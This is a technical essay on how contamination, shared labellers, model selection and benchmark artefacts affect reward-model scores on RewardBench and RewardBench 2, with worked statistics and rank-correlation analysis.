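In 2024, Skywork AI released two scalar preference models trained on about 80,000 public pairs. The larger, built on Gemma 2 27B, ranked first on the RewardBench leaderboard with an average score of 93.8%. The smaller, built on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 92.5%. While Liu and colleagues were writing their paper on the models, RewardBench's maintainers told them that about 5,000 of the training prompts might overlap with the benchmark.

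These prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a synthetic dataset that supplied 27,785 of the pairs. The Magpie method gives a chatbot only the text that normally comes before a user's message. The chatbot then writes a plausible user request and answers it. Magpie Ultra used Llama 3.1 405B, and RewardBench's maintainers suspect that this model had trained on some of the benchmark's prompts and reproduced them. Nobody has confirmed this, but the suspicion is reasonable because RewardBench borrows items from older test sets, some of which took prompts from popular training data such as Alpaca.

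The maintainers supplied a script that searches for shared runs of 7 to 13 words. Liu and colleagues ran it on their own data and on two other widely used collections. They then removed the matching pairs from Magpie Ultra and released the remaining 77,000 or so pairs as version 0.2.

| Training dataset | RewardBench prompts with a match | Training prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
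| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork 80K, v0.1 | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork 80K, v0.2 | 460 | 445 |

The cleaning removed more than 90% of the matching training prompts, but 460 of the 673 affected RewardBench prompts still had a match in the remaining data. Liu and colleagues think these remaining matches are probably benign. v0.1 had about eight matching training prompts for every matching test prompt, which suggests that many matches were variants or stock phrases rather than copies of whole questions.

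The number of matches is also a poor guide to scores. Preference 700K has the most, but the same two base models scored only 86.9% and 88.1% on RewardBench when Liu and colleagues trained them on it. The matches may still have had an effect, since the collections differ in many other ways.

Both Skywork models scored higher when retrained on v0.2, but they should have scored lower if the overlap had inflated the original results. The table gives percentage accuracy on RewardBench.

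| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, v0.1 | 95.8 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 96.2 | 92.5 |
| Llama 8B, v0.2 | 94.7 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 96.7 | 93.1 |
| Gemma 27B, v0.1 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 | 93.8 |
| Gemma 27B, v0.2 | 96.1 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 | 94.3 |

Removing every remaining pair with a matched prompt gave nearly identical results. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs taught preferences that conflict with those RewardBench measures. They did not test this explanation.

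The differences in score between the two versions may be due to chance. RewardBench has about 3,000 pairs, so a score of 94% has a standard error of about 0.4 points, or slightly more because the average gives equal weight to four categories of very different sizes. Testing both versions on the same pairs makes the comparison more precise. Even so, if the two Gemma models chose differently on 3% of the pairs, their 0.5-point difference would have a 95% interval of about ±0.6 points. The Llama model's similar rise adds only a little confidence, because it comes from the same test pairs and the same change in training data. The interval also leaves out variation between training runs, and Liu and colleagues report only one score for each version.

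The original and retrained models may have differed in more than their training data. Liu and colleagues kept the same hyperparameters for the retraining, but they mention early stopping, based on a small validation set of Magpie pairs, only for the retrained models. They describe the original training as two passes through the data. If the original models completed both passes and the retrained models stopped when they did best on the validation set, early stopping could explain some or all of the gain.

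We can check their explanation by looking at where the labels came from. An older reward model, ArmoRM, labelled the Magpie pairs by scoring five responses to each prompt, with the highest becoming the chosen response and the lowest the rejected one. Training on the removed pairs therefore taught a model ArmoRM's preferences, which mostly agree with RewardBench's, since ArmoRM scores 90.8% there. ArmoRM is weakest on Chat Hard, at 76.8%, so removing its labels should have helped most in that category. The Llama model gained 1.1 points on Chat Hard, but the Gemma model lost 1.5. Both models improved on Safety and Reasoning, although ArmoRM already scored 92.2% and 97.3% on them. The explanation could still be right, because ArmoRM may have been less reliable on the removed prompts than elsewhere, but these scores give little reason to believe it.

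As a control, the researchers could remove the same number of Magpie Ultra pairs at random, leave the matching ones in, and retrain with the same stopping rule. If the score rose by half a point again, the overlap would not be the cause. They could also use the model trained on the cleaned data to score the removed pairs. If its preferences differed from those labels much more often than from the labels on other held-out Magpie pairs, that would support their account.

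Results on RewardBench 2 provide a partial check, because most of its prompts were unpublished when Skywork trained these models. Malik and colleagues report 75.3% for the cleaned Gemma model (v0.2) and 75.8% for the entry without a version number, which is presumably the original. The cleaned model, which led by half a point on the old benchmark, therefore trails by half a point on the new one. That difference is too small to separate the two models, because three of the six categories in RewardBench 2 have fewer than 200 items and the standard error is more than a point. If contamination had substantially inflated the original model's RewardBench score, that model should have lost ground to the cleaned one on unfamiliar prompts, but it did not.

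The Skywork case is weak evidence either way. There is no sign that several thousand matching prompts raised the score, and the case doesn't establish that removing them made the models better. Only the prompts matched, while the responses and labels differed, so we can't infer from it how copied pairs would affect scores.

### Overlap in rival models' training data

Overlap can also distort comparisons between models. In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a generative judge that can search Wikipedia and scientific papers before deciding which of two answers is better. They compared it with other judges built on the same 7-billion-parameter model, using two benchmarks outside its training data. The figures below are percentage accuracies.

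| Judge | Training examples | PandaLM | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenReward | 27,000 | 79.4 | 77.7 |
| RM-R1 | 72,000 | 72.7 | 68.3 |
| JudgeLRM | 100,000 | 72.4 | 74.5 |

Hu and colleagues thought OpenReward's advantage on RewardBench was smaller than it should have been, and searched each judge's training data for RewardBench's test cases. They found substantial overlap for JudgeLRM and RM-R1, and very little for OpenReward. They conclude that OpenReward's results come mainly from generalisation rather than memorisation.

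The scores support the idea that overlap with RewardBench helped JudgeLRM, but not that it helped RM-R1. OpenReward leads JudgeLRM by 7.1 points on PandaLM and by 3.2 on RewardBench, as one would expect if JudgeLRM had benefited from familiar test cases. But OpenReward's lead over RM-R1 is larger on RewardBench (9.3 points) than on PandaLM (6.7), although RM-R1's training data also overlap with RewardBench. Overlap may have helped one model more than the other, or the two benchmarks may suit different judges. Separate accuracies for the overlapping and non-overlapping RewardBench items would be more informative, because any advantage JudgeLRM gained from memory should appear mainly on the overlapping items.

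Because OpenReward's own overlap is low, memorised preference pairs can't explain much of its 77.7% score. The base model's pretraining data could still have included RewardBench, but all three judges share that base model, so this is unlikely to explain the differences between their scores.

### Prompts that nobody had published

Test designers can avoid much of this investigation by using new material. About 70% of RewardBench 2's prompts were unpublished. Malik and colleagues took these from chatbot conversations that the WildChat project had collected with users' consent. They started with around 3,000 good prompts and kept 1,865 after further checks. They also compared the prompts with twenty widely used tests of language models and made sure none overlapped.

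That comparison looked for overlap between the benchmark and public chatbot tests. Researchers often use those tests to check whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts how useful it is for improving a chatbot. If the benchmark reused the tests' questions, the two results could agree partly because of the shared items. The comparison did not cover the datasets used to train reward models. An unreleased prompt is unlikely to appear in those datasets, but people ask chatbots many of the same things, so the datasets could contain a near copy from a public conversation.

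The other 30% of the prompts are less protected against leakage. The 450 safety items come from the existing dataset CoCoNot, while the researchers wrote 102 items themselves to test how models treat several equally correct answers. Any prompt can end up in training data once it is published, so a RewardBench 2 result from a model trained before the benchmark's release is better evidence than the same result from a model trained a year later. A private test of essays or campaign messages has the same problem once its creator shares the items or sends them to a company that may train on user submissions.

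### When one model supplies both sets of labels

New test prompts don't prevent leakage through a labeller shared with the training data, and RewardBench 2 may be an example. For its factuality items, Malik and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort answers into accurate and inaccurate, and kept only the items on which Claude agreed. They also trained preference models on two collections: the Tulu mix, in which GPT-4o had chosen between the responses, and Skywork's, in which the labels came from people, GPT-4 and ArmoRM. With each of five base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the best model trained on the Tulu mix was 8.5 to 12.9 points more accurate on the factuality items than its Skywork counterpart.

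Some of that gap may exist because GPT-4o helped to label both the training and the test data. The Tulu mix could also simply teach more about facts. Safety shows the opposite pattern, with Skywork's data doing better on all five base models even though GPT-4o also helped to judge those test responses. However, people then checked every safety item by hand, which would have removed some of GPT-4o's peculiarities. Relabelling the factuality items with human fact-checkers would help to show whether GPT-4o's labelling contributed to the gap.

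Li and colleagues call the general problem "preference leakage" and have measured it in text generators. They gave 30,000 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and used each model's responses to train a separate copy of a smaller "student" model. The three large models then judged the students' answers to public test questions, comparing two students at a time. If a judge favours its own student, that student should win more often when its teacher is the judge than when the other student's teacher is.

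Write w(i, j) for the percentage of comparisons that judge j awards to student i. For students A and B, the preference leakage score is

$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w(A,A) - m_A}{m_A} + \frac{w(B,B) - m_B}{m_B}\right)$$

where m_A is the average of w(A, A) and w(A, B), and m_B is the average of w(B, B) and w(B, A). In one comparison, GPT-4o's student won 55.1% of the time with GPT-4o as judge but only 36.8% with Gemini as judge, so m_A is 45.95. Gemini's student won 63.2% under Gemini and 44.9% under GPT-4o, so m_B is 54.05. Both differences in the formula are 9.15, which gives a score of 18.4%. When two students are about equally good, the score is close to the gap between the judges' win rates, here 18.3 percentage points. The gap was enough to reverse the winner.

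The table gives average scores over two sets of test questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Models acting as teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

GPT-4o and Llama may still judge unfairly despite their scores near zero, because the formula detects only differences between judges, and a preference they share would cancel out. Detecting a shared preference requires human labels. Li and colleagues collected some for 100 questions and found that Gemini favoured its students most and Llama least.

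Much of the bias seems to come from style. In a later run, Li and colleagues had another language model rewrite the students' responses to remove either style or formatting while keeping the content. The score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when style was removed, and to 9.8% when formatting was removed. Leakage was also greater on open-ended tasks such as writing than on mathematics. Tests that use a language model's labels are therefore likely to be more biased for models of writing quality than for models of mathematical correctness.

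The bias was weaker when the judge was less closely related to the teacher. The average score was 8.9% when the judges were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which belong to the same series as the teachers, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. It was 2.8% when the judges came from older series by the same companies. The bias also depended on what the teacher supplied. When the teachers only chose between pairs of existing responses, and the students learned from those choices, the score was 5.2% instead of 23.6%. Li and colleagues did not test preference models, and this setup is the closest to training one. But the 5.2% probably understates the risk, because a preference model learns to reproduce the labeller's verdicts directly, while a text generator picks up the labeller's preferences only indirectly, through what it learns to write.

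Malik and colleagues found a related bias in trained preference models. They had preference models with different base models rank eight text generators' responses to 977 prompts. The models tended to rank text from their own base model, or from its close relatives, slightly higher than other preference models did. The pattern held when the researchers separated the models by training data. Test pairs should therefore come from a broad range of generators, so that no base model has a large advantage.

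A researcher can measure how much a model benefits from sharing a labeller with its test set by having two judges, A and B, label the same training pairs and the same test pairs. Suppose a model trained on A's labels matches 80% of A's test labels and 71% of B's, while a model trained on B's labels matches 74% of A's and 77% of B's. Using the same labeller for training and testing then raises accuracy by 80 − 74 = 6 percentage points on A's test labels and 77 − 71 = 6 on B's. The researcher could then have people label the same test pairs to see how much of each model's accuracy remains when it is scored against human labels.

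### Planting test items in the training data

Searching for overlap between the training and test data shows what may have leaked, but not how much the leak raised the score. Matched items may be easier or more common than unmatched ones, and training on data that resembles the test can legitimately improve a model. Researchers can separate these effects in an experiment by deliberately adding test data to the training data.

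The researcher divides a set of test pairs at random into two halves and trains two preference models from the same base model. The first sees only ordinary training data. The second sees the same data, except that one half of the test pairs, with labels, replaces an equal number of ordinary pairs. Both models train for the same number of steps under the same stopping rule. The researcher then tests both models on both halves. Write L for accuracy on the leaked half and C for accuracy on the clean half, with a subscript 0 for the uncontaminated model and 1 for the contaminated one:

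$$\text{leakage effect} = (L_1 - L_0) - (C_1 - C_0)$$

Suppose a researcher adds half of the test pairs to the training data, and accuracy rises from 80% to 87% on the leaked half and from 80% to 82% on the clean half. The 2-point gain on the clean half shows that training on the leaked pairs also helps on items the model has never seen. Leakage accounts for the other 5 points of the gain on the leaked half. Without the clean half, the researcher would have attributed all 7 points to leakage.

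This design needs a lot of pairs. If each half has 500 pairs and the two models disagree on 15% of them, the estimate of 5 points has a 95% interval of almost ±5 points. With 2,000 pairs in each half, the interval shrinks to about ±2.4. Retraining with different random seeds would show how much the result varies between runs.

Researchers can compare the contamination routes by varying what they plant in the training data. One version adds only the test prompts, with new responses and labels, as in the Skywork case. Another adds paraphrased or translated pairs, which n-gram matching would miss. A third adds the original pairs with their labels reversed. If accuracy on those items falls well below accuracy on the clean half, the model must be relying on memory. To imitate contamination in pretraining, researchers can train the base language model on the test texts before preference training.

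The result applies to the amount and kind of leakage that the researcher planted. A pair that appears once among 80,000 may have much less effect than one that appears ten times, so the planted leakage should match what a search of the real training data found.

Skywork's two versions allow a rougher comparison without planting anything. Of the RewardBench prompts that matched v0.1, 213 no longer match v0.2. If contamination helped the original models, their advantage over the retrained ones should be larger on items with those prompts than on items that never had a match. With so few prompts, though, sampling error alone could produce a difference of about 3 points if each prompt had one item and the original and retrained models disagreed on 5% of them.

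## Can a model overfit a benchmark it never trained on?

Developers can fit a preference model to a benchmark without training on any of its items. If they try several datasets, loss functions and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and keep whichever gives the best benchmark score, they have used the benchmark to choose the model. Ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training pairs, is a different problem and needs different checks.

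### Memorising the training pairs

A model that has overfitted its training pairs predicts their labels much better than those of new pairs from the same source. For example, it might be right on 95% of its training pairs but only 75% of held-out ones. If annotators disagree as often as OpenAI's summary labellers did, even a model that always predicted the majority label would match at most about 84% of individual labels, so any training accuracy above that must come from memorising labels.

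The gap alone doesn't show that training went on too long. If another pass through the data brings training accuracy to 98% and held-out accuracy to 76%, the gap has widened but the model has still improved. Developers should stop when held-out accuracy stops rising.

Held-out loss can reveal a problem that accuracy does not. When each pair has a single label, a model can always lower its training loss by widening the score gaps on pairs it already gets right, so training for a long time tends to produce extreme scores. Suppose a model scores the rejected response in a held-out pair 0.5 points above the preferred one, and further training widens that gap to 3 points. Its accuracy stays the same, but its loss on that pair rises from 0.97 to 3.05.

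*Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) proposes softening the labels during training. After each model update, the algorithm moves each label towards the model's current predicted probability. If the model predicts 0.7 for a pair labelled 1, a step of 0.1 changes the label to 0.97. Extreme scores then lower the loss less, and comparisons that are rare in the data change the scores very little.

A simpler precaution is to train for one epoch, a single pass through the data. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's paper on its language model of that name, reports that the company's reward models memorised so much that their performance collapsed in a second epoch. Cohere therefore trained in two stages on different data, first on about 4 million lower-quality pairs and then on about 350,000 better ones.

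Others have found extra epochs harmless or useful. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of how response length affects preference training, continued until held-out accuracy stopped rising, usually after one or two epochs. Even after five, accuracy had not fallen significantly. Malik and colleagues compared one, two and three epochs directly, with these average scores on RewardBench 2:

| Base model and training data | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
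|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, Tulu data | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B, Tulu data | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B, Tulu data | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B, Skywork data | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Tulu data | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

A second epoch helped in four of the five settings, though the two smallest gains are within the margin of error. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's weights, and at the highest rate every extra epoch lowered the score. This may explain Cohere's experience, since its first stage used a peak rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵, twice the highest in the table. But Cohere also used large batches of 1,024, which usually tolerate higher rates, so the results are only roughly comparable. The one-epoch rule seems to be a sensible default at high learning rates but too strict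 at low ones.

Malik and colleagues compared these settings on RewardBench 2 itself and dropped three-epoch training from their later experiments because of the results. This is reasonable in a study of training methods, but the highest score in any such comparison tends to be slightly too high.

### The best of 20 equal models

If 20 preference models each have a true accuracy of 90% and are tested on the same 1,000 pairs, each measured score has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or 0.95 percentage points. If the models' errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will on average be 1.87 standard errors above 90%, or about 91.8%. On 1,000 new pairs, the model with that score would average 90%. A developer who reports 91.8% therefore overstates the model's accuracy by 1.8 points through chance, even though no test pair was in the training data.

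Small test sets make this worse, which matters for writing quality and persuasiveness because human labels are expensive. On a test set of 300 pairs, the best of 20 models that each have a true accuracy of 75% would score almost 80%.

Real models make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the effect. If a test happens to contain unusually easy items, all 20 scores rise together, and this shared luck doesn't help one model to beat another. Let p be the models' true accuracy, n the number of pairs and ρ the correlation between two models' results on the same item. The expected best score among k models is approximately

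$$p + c_k \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}\,\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

where c_k is the average value of the largest of k draws from a standard normal distribution, or 1.87 for 20 draws.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured how similar such errors are in image recognition. Among 66 models for ImageNet, a standard test, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.6, which would lower the best score among our 20 models from 91.8% to about 91.1%. All 20 scores could still be too high or too low together.

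The formula also assumes that the developer fixes all the models before testing any of them. Using each result to design the next model can cause more overfitting. If 101 models chose at random on 1,000 pairs, the best would score about 54%. But if a developer reversed all the choices of every model that scored below 50% and then let the 101 models vote, the vote would be right on about 60% of these pairs and 50% of new ones. Mania and colleagues explain that error grows with √(log k / n) when the models are fixed in advance, but can grow with √(k / n) when earlier scores guide later choices.

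There is little sign of this kind of overfitting in image recognition. Mania and colleagues describe a replication in which researchers followed the original procedures to build new test sets for ImageNet and another benchmark, CIFAR-10. Scores generally fell, but models that did better on the old tests also did better on the new ones, even though the old tests had been reused for almost a decade. This is somewhat reassuring about public benchmarks, although ImageNet's test set, with 50,000 images, is about 17 times the size of RewardBench.

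A team that tests its model only once can still benefit from other teams' selection of models that scored well on the same test set. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) points out that each published model carries some information about the test set, which newer models inherit. This is a real concern for RewardBench, because *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) reports that 16 of its top 20 models share a base model, directly or indirectly, or were trained on very similar data. Their errors are probably correlated, which limits how much luck can raise the top score. But if their common ancestor was fitted to RewardBench, all of them may have inherited the fit.

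### Skywork's loss functions and unreleased models

Skywork's 2024 report describes this kind of selection. Liu and colleagues trained Gemma 2 27B with eight loss functions and compared the results on RewardBench. The standard Bradley-Terry loss averaged 93.8%, and a version that divides the score difference by a constant averaged 93.7%. Three others scored between 93.3% and 93.6%.

The researchers conclude that the standard loss is the best overall, but chance could have produced this ranking. On about 3,000 items, five equally good models with a correlation of 0.6 would typically differ by about 0.6 points from best to worst, and these five differ by 0.5. There is also little reason to expect a difference between the top two, because the scoring layer can cancel the constant by rescaling its weights. The comparison does give evidence against the cross-entropy loss, which scored 87.6% and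 labels each response as good or bad separately instead of comparing the two responses.

Picking the best of those five losses would have inflated the reported score by only about 0.3 points. Later changes to the training data produced much larger gains. After releasing their models, Liu and colleagues inspected the data by hand and filtered it further with several language models. Training on the 66,000 pairs they kept raised the 27B model's score to 96.3%. Adding 20,000 previously discarded pairs raised it to 96.8%, 3 points above the released model. The 8B model also gained 3 points, reaching 95.5%. The researchers held these models back for further testing in reinforcement learning, and said it was unclear whether the scores reflected overfitting or a better reward signal.

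Picking one lucky model can't explain a 3-point gain, because even the best of 1,000 independent models with the same true accuracy would score only about 1.4 points too high. A long series of filtering decisions could add more if each was based on RewardBench scores. Leaked prompts are an unlikely explanation, since removing most of the known matches from the earlier data hadn't lowered the scores. The models may have been better, or they may have learned patterns from the filtered data that raise RewardBench scores without matching what people value. Testing them on benchmarks that had played no part in the filtering would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

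### Artefacts and saturation

Preferences that have little to do with quality can raise a model's score on RewardBench. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points to artefacts, accidental features that give away the label. In the mathematics items, chosen responses put the final answer in a box, while rejected responses put it after the words "# Answer". A model that prefers boxes can therefore do well without checking any mathematics. GPT-4 also supplied the labels for some Chat Hard items, which favours models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

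Adding more items of the same kind would reduce sampling error but leave the artefacts in place. A researcher could measure the artefacts' effect by putting both answers in the same format and seeing how far accuracy falls. For the Chat Hard items, people could relabel the pairs.

Wang and colleagues also consider RewardBench saturated, because the top models exceed 95%. At that level a model gets about 150 of the 3,000 items wrong, and a half-point lead is about 15 items. Some of the remaining errors may be due to faulty labels, and on those items a model can improve its score only by reproducing the benchmark's mistakes.

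Wang and colleagues therefore used RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but selection can affect those scores too. They trained nine scalar models on different parts of HelpSteer3-Preference. These scored between 68.9% and 73.7% on JudgeBench, and the abstract reports the highest score. With only 350 pairs and a correlation of 0.6 between the models' results, the best and worst of nine equally accurate models would typically differ by about 4.6 points, close to the 4.8 observed. Much of the top model's lead over the other eight could therefore be luck. But the nine models average 70.5%, well above the 64.3% cited for the previous leader, so picking the luckiest of the nine can't explain the whole improvement.

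### The 20-point drop on RewardBench 2

Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. Overfitting to the older benchmark could explain the gap, but so could the lower chance score of the newer benchmark's best-of-four format, or its harder items. For some factuality items, for instance, the designers told language models to insert subtle errors. They also included errors that the models made naturally, which proved even harder to detect.

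If overfitting caused most of the drop, scores should drop much less for models that nobody tuned to RewardBench. The table combines scores from the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper with those Malik and colleagues report for their own models.

| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Gemma 27B, v0.2 | 94.3 | 75.3 | 19.0 |
| LDL-Reward Gemma 27B | 95.0 | 72.5 | 22.5 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 90.4 | 66.5 | 23.9 |
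| InternLM2 20B | 90.2 | 56.3 | 33.9 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 89.0 | 64.8 | 24.2 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 86.7 | 64.9 | 21.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 84.2 | 64.7 | 19.5 |
| Four models by Malik and colleagues | 88.3–89.3 | 67.1–72.6 | 16.3–21.2 |

GPT-4o and Claude are general chatbots that were not built to win a reward-model leaderboard, yet their scores fall about as far as those of Skywork's model. Malik and colleagues tuned their own models to help train text generators or for open-ended exploration. Excluding three that they included as poor performers, these models' scores fall by 15 to 27 points. Most of the drop therefore probably comes from the new format and the harder items.

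Comparing models with similar RewardBench scores is a better test of whether overfitting contributed. ArmoRM, InternLM2 and OffsetBias score between 89.0% and 90.4% on RewardBench, close to the 88.3% to 89.3% of the four models in the last row, but all three score lower than any of those four on RewardBench 2. We would expect this if the public models had been fitted to the older benchmark. Malik and colleagues suspect they were, because scores on the two benchmarks agree less closely for outside models than for their own.

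The difference between the four models and the three public ones could also have causes other than overfitting. The four were trained later and from different base models. GPT-4o labelled some of their training data and also helped label RewardBench 2's factuality items. Malik and colleagues also used RewardBench 2 scores to choose some training settings. So the comparison suggests some overfitting to RewardBench but doesn't show how much.

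A cleaner test would copy the ImageNet replication. Researchers would write new items using RewardBench's original procedure and two-response format, then measure how much each model's accuracy drops from the original items to the new ones. They would compare the drop for models selected on RewardBench with the drop for models whose developers had never used it.

### Keeping the final test out of the choices

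The most direct remedy is to choose data, losses and checkpoints on one set of pairs and report accuracy on another. In the example of 20 equal models, the winner would still score about 91.8% on the selection set, but would average 90% on the reporting set. This approach requires extra labelled pairs, which a developer could otherwise use for training. If two models are each 90% accurate and their results have a correlation of 0.6, the selection set needs about 2,800 independent pairs to measure the difference between them to within 1 point.

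For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues chose checkpoints by their accuracy on human-verified pairs. They also searched for new training examples that resembled the pairs the model got wrong. Accuracy on the human-verified pairs would therefore be an optimistic estimate. As a further check, they kept another human-labelled set whose scores did not affect the process.

With a private test, an organisation keeps the items secret and runs other people's models on them. Developers can still select models that happen to score well on the test if they can submit as many as they like and see every score. To limit this, the organisation can cap submissions or report a new score only when it beats the previous best. It can also add random noise to the scores, which, according to Mania and colleagues, supports quadratically more tests in the worst case than reporting exact scores. But noise hides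 small improvements. Outsiders also can't search a secret test for artefacts like RewardBench's boxed answers, and developers must be willing to hand over their models or give the organisation access to them.

Refreshing the items gives developers less time to fit their models to any one version, but each refresh takes work. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues checked every mathematics and safety item by hand and discarded around 30% of the factuality items because GPT-4o and Claude disagreed about them. A test of writing quality would also need new readers each time. Scores on different versions aren't directly comparable, so someone also has to rerun the older models, including any their developers have withdrawn.

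## Do different benchmarks rank the same models in the same order?

A preference model's score usually changes between benchmarks because some have harder items. This matters little to a developer choosing between models, as long as every benchmark puts the models in the same order. Correlation coefficients measure how closely two benchmarks agree, but they depend heavily on which models researchers compare.

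### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

Suppose two benchmarks give model i the scores xᵢ and yᵢ, and that n models took both. Pearson's correlation compares the scores themselves:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Pearson's correlation equals 1 when the models' scores on two benchmarks, plotted against each other, lie on a straight rising line. It works best when the size of the gaps between models matters and no model is extreme, because one very weak model can dominate the calculation. It can be below 1 even when two benchmarks rank the models identically, if their formats differ, because accuracy on pairs and accuracy on a best-of-four test aren't linearly related.

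Spearman's correlation replaces each score with its rank and then applies Pearson's formula, so only the order counts. If no models tie, and dᵢ is the difference between a model's two ranks, this simplifies to

$$r_S = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Kendall's correlation looks at every pair of models. If the two benchmarks agree on the order of C pairs and disagree on D pairs, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

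Kendall's τ is the easiest rank correlation to interpret, and it suits short lists of models. A τ of 0.5 means that two benchmarks agree on the order of 75% of pairs of models, assuming no ties.

In the following example, the second test reverses the top four of eight models.

| Model | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 90 | 88 | 86 | 84 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
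| Second test | 84 | 86 | 88 | 90 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 |

The squared rank differences are 9, 1, 1 and 9, followed by four zeros, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − 120/504, or 0.76. Of the 28 pairs of models, 22 are in the same order on both tests and six are reversed, so Kendall's correlation is 16/28, or 0.57. Pearson's correlation is 0.98, because the large gaps between the weaker models outweigh the small gaps at the top. But among the top four models, all three correlations are −1, so a developer who wanted the best model would choose A by the first test and D by the second.

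Comparing how two benchmarks rank models requires a rule for ties, especially when the tests are small. *EvalBuilder* (2026), which checks whether benchmarks generated by language models preserve the rankings of the originals, reports the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order. It leaves out pairs that tie on the original benchmark and counts a tie on the new one as an error. A common variant of Kendall's correlation, τ-b, instead adjusts the denominator for ties on either benchmark.

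### RewardBench 2's correlation matrix

Malik and colleagues tested 17 of their own preference models on five evaluations and calculated the Pearson correlation for each pair of evaluations.

| | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | PPE, human votes | PPE, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| RewardBench 2 | | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| RM-Bench | | | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| PPE, human votes | | | | 0.93 |

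Seventeen models are a small sample, so these numbers are only tentative evidence that the choice of benchmark hardly matters. For r = 0.89, the 95% interval runs from 0.72 to 0.96. The usual method converts r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), whose standard error is about 1/√(n − 3), and then converts the ends of the interval for z back to correlations. Here z is 1.42 and the standard error is 0.27, which gives an interval for z from 0.90 to 1.95.

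The true uncertainty is larger, because the formula assumes 17 independent models. Fourteen started from versions of Tulu 3 8B and the other three from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which was built on the same base model. All 17 learned from Tulu's preference data, Skywork's or both, and some differ only in learning rate or number of epochs. If they carried only as much information as eight independent models, the interval would run from about 0.50 to 0.98.

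The formula also assumes that no small group of models dominates the result, but three models do here. Malik and colleagues trained these three on flipped preference labels to be weak controls. The weakest was right on 6% of RewardBench 2, where chance is 25%, and on 22% of RewardBench, where chance is 50%. Such a model would rank last on almost any test. Leaving out the three controls lowers the correlation between RewardBench 2 and PPE's human votes from 0.89 to 0.46, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.80. Leaving out the next-weakest model as well lowers it to 0.14.

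Statisticians call this effect range restriction. If the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, and selection reduces the standard deviation of the models' scores on one test to a fraction u of its former value, a correlation r becomes

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

Halving the spread of scores lowers a correlation of 0.90 to 0.72. Removing the controls cuts the standard deviation on RewardBench 2 from 18.1 points to 6.6, and the formula predicts a correlation a little under 0.6 for that spread. We would therefore expect most of the fall to 0.46 from comparing models of similar quality. The lower figure is the relevant one for a developer choosing between good models, because their scores fall in this narrower range.

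Even with all 17 models, the Spearman rank correlation between RewardBench 2 and the human votes is only 0.56, compared with 0.96 between RewardBench 2 and RewardBench. The two benchmarks, which mostly measure correctness and safety, give nearly the same order, but it differs quite a bit from the order given by chatbot users' votes, so a model's rank on these benchmarks may be a poor guide to what readers like.

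### Models from other developers

RewardBench and RewardBench 2 agree less closely on outside models, which led Malik and colleagues to suspect "metric capture", meaning that these models had been fitted to the older benchmark.

The next table helps to check this interpretation by showing how RewardBench correlates with four other evaluations in three groups of models. The last column uses scores that the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper by Liu and colleagues reports for eight public scalar models.

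| Pearson correlation of RewardBench with | Malik and colleagues' 17 models | The same without the three controls | Eight public models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| RM-Bench | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| PPE, correctness | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.24 |

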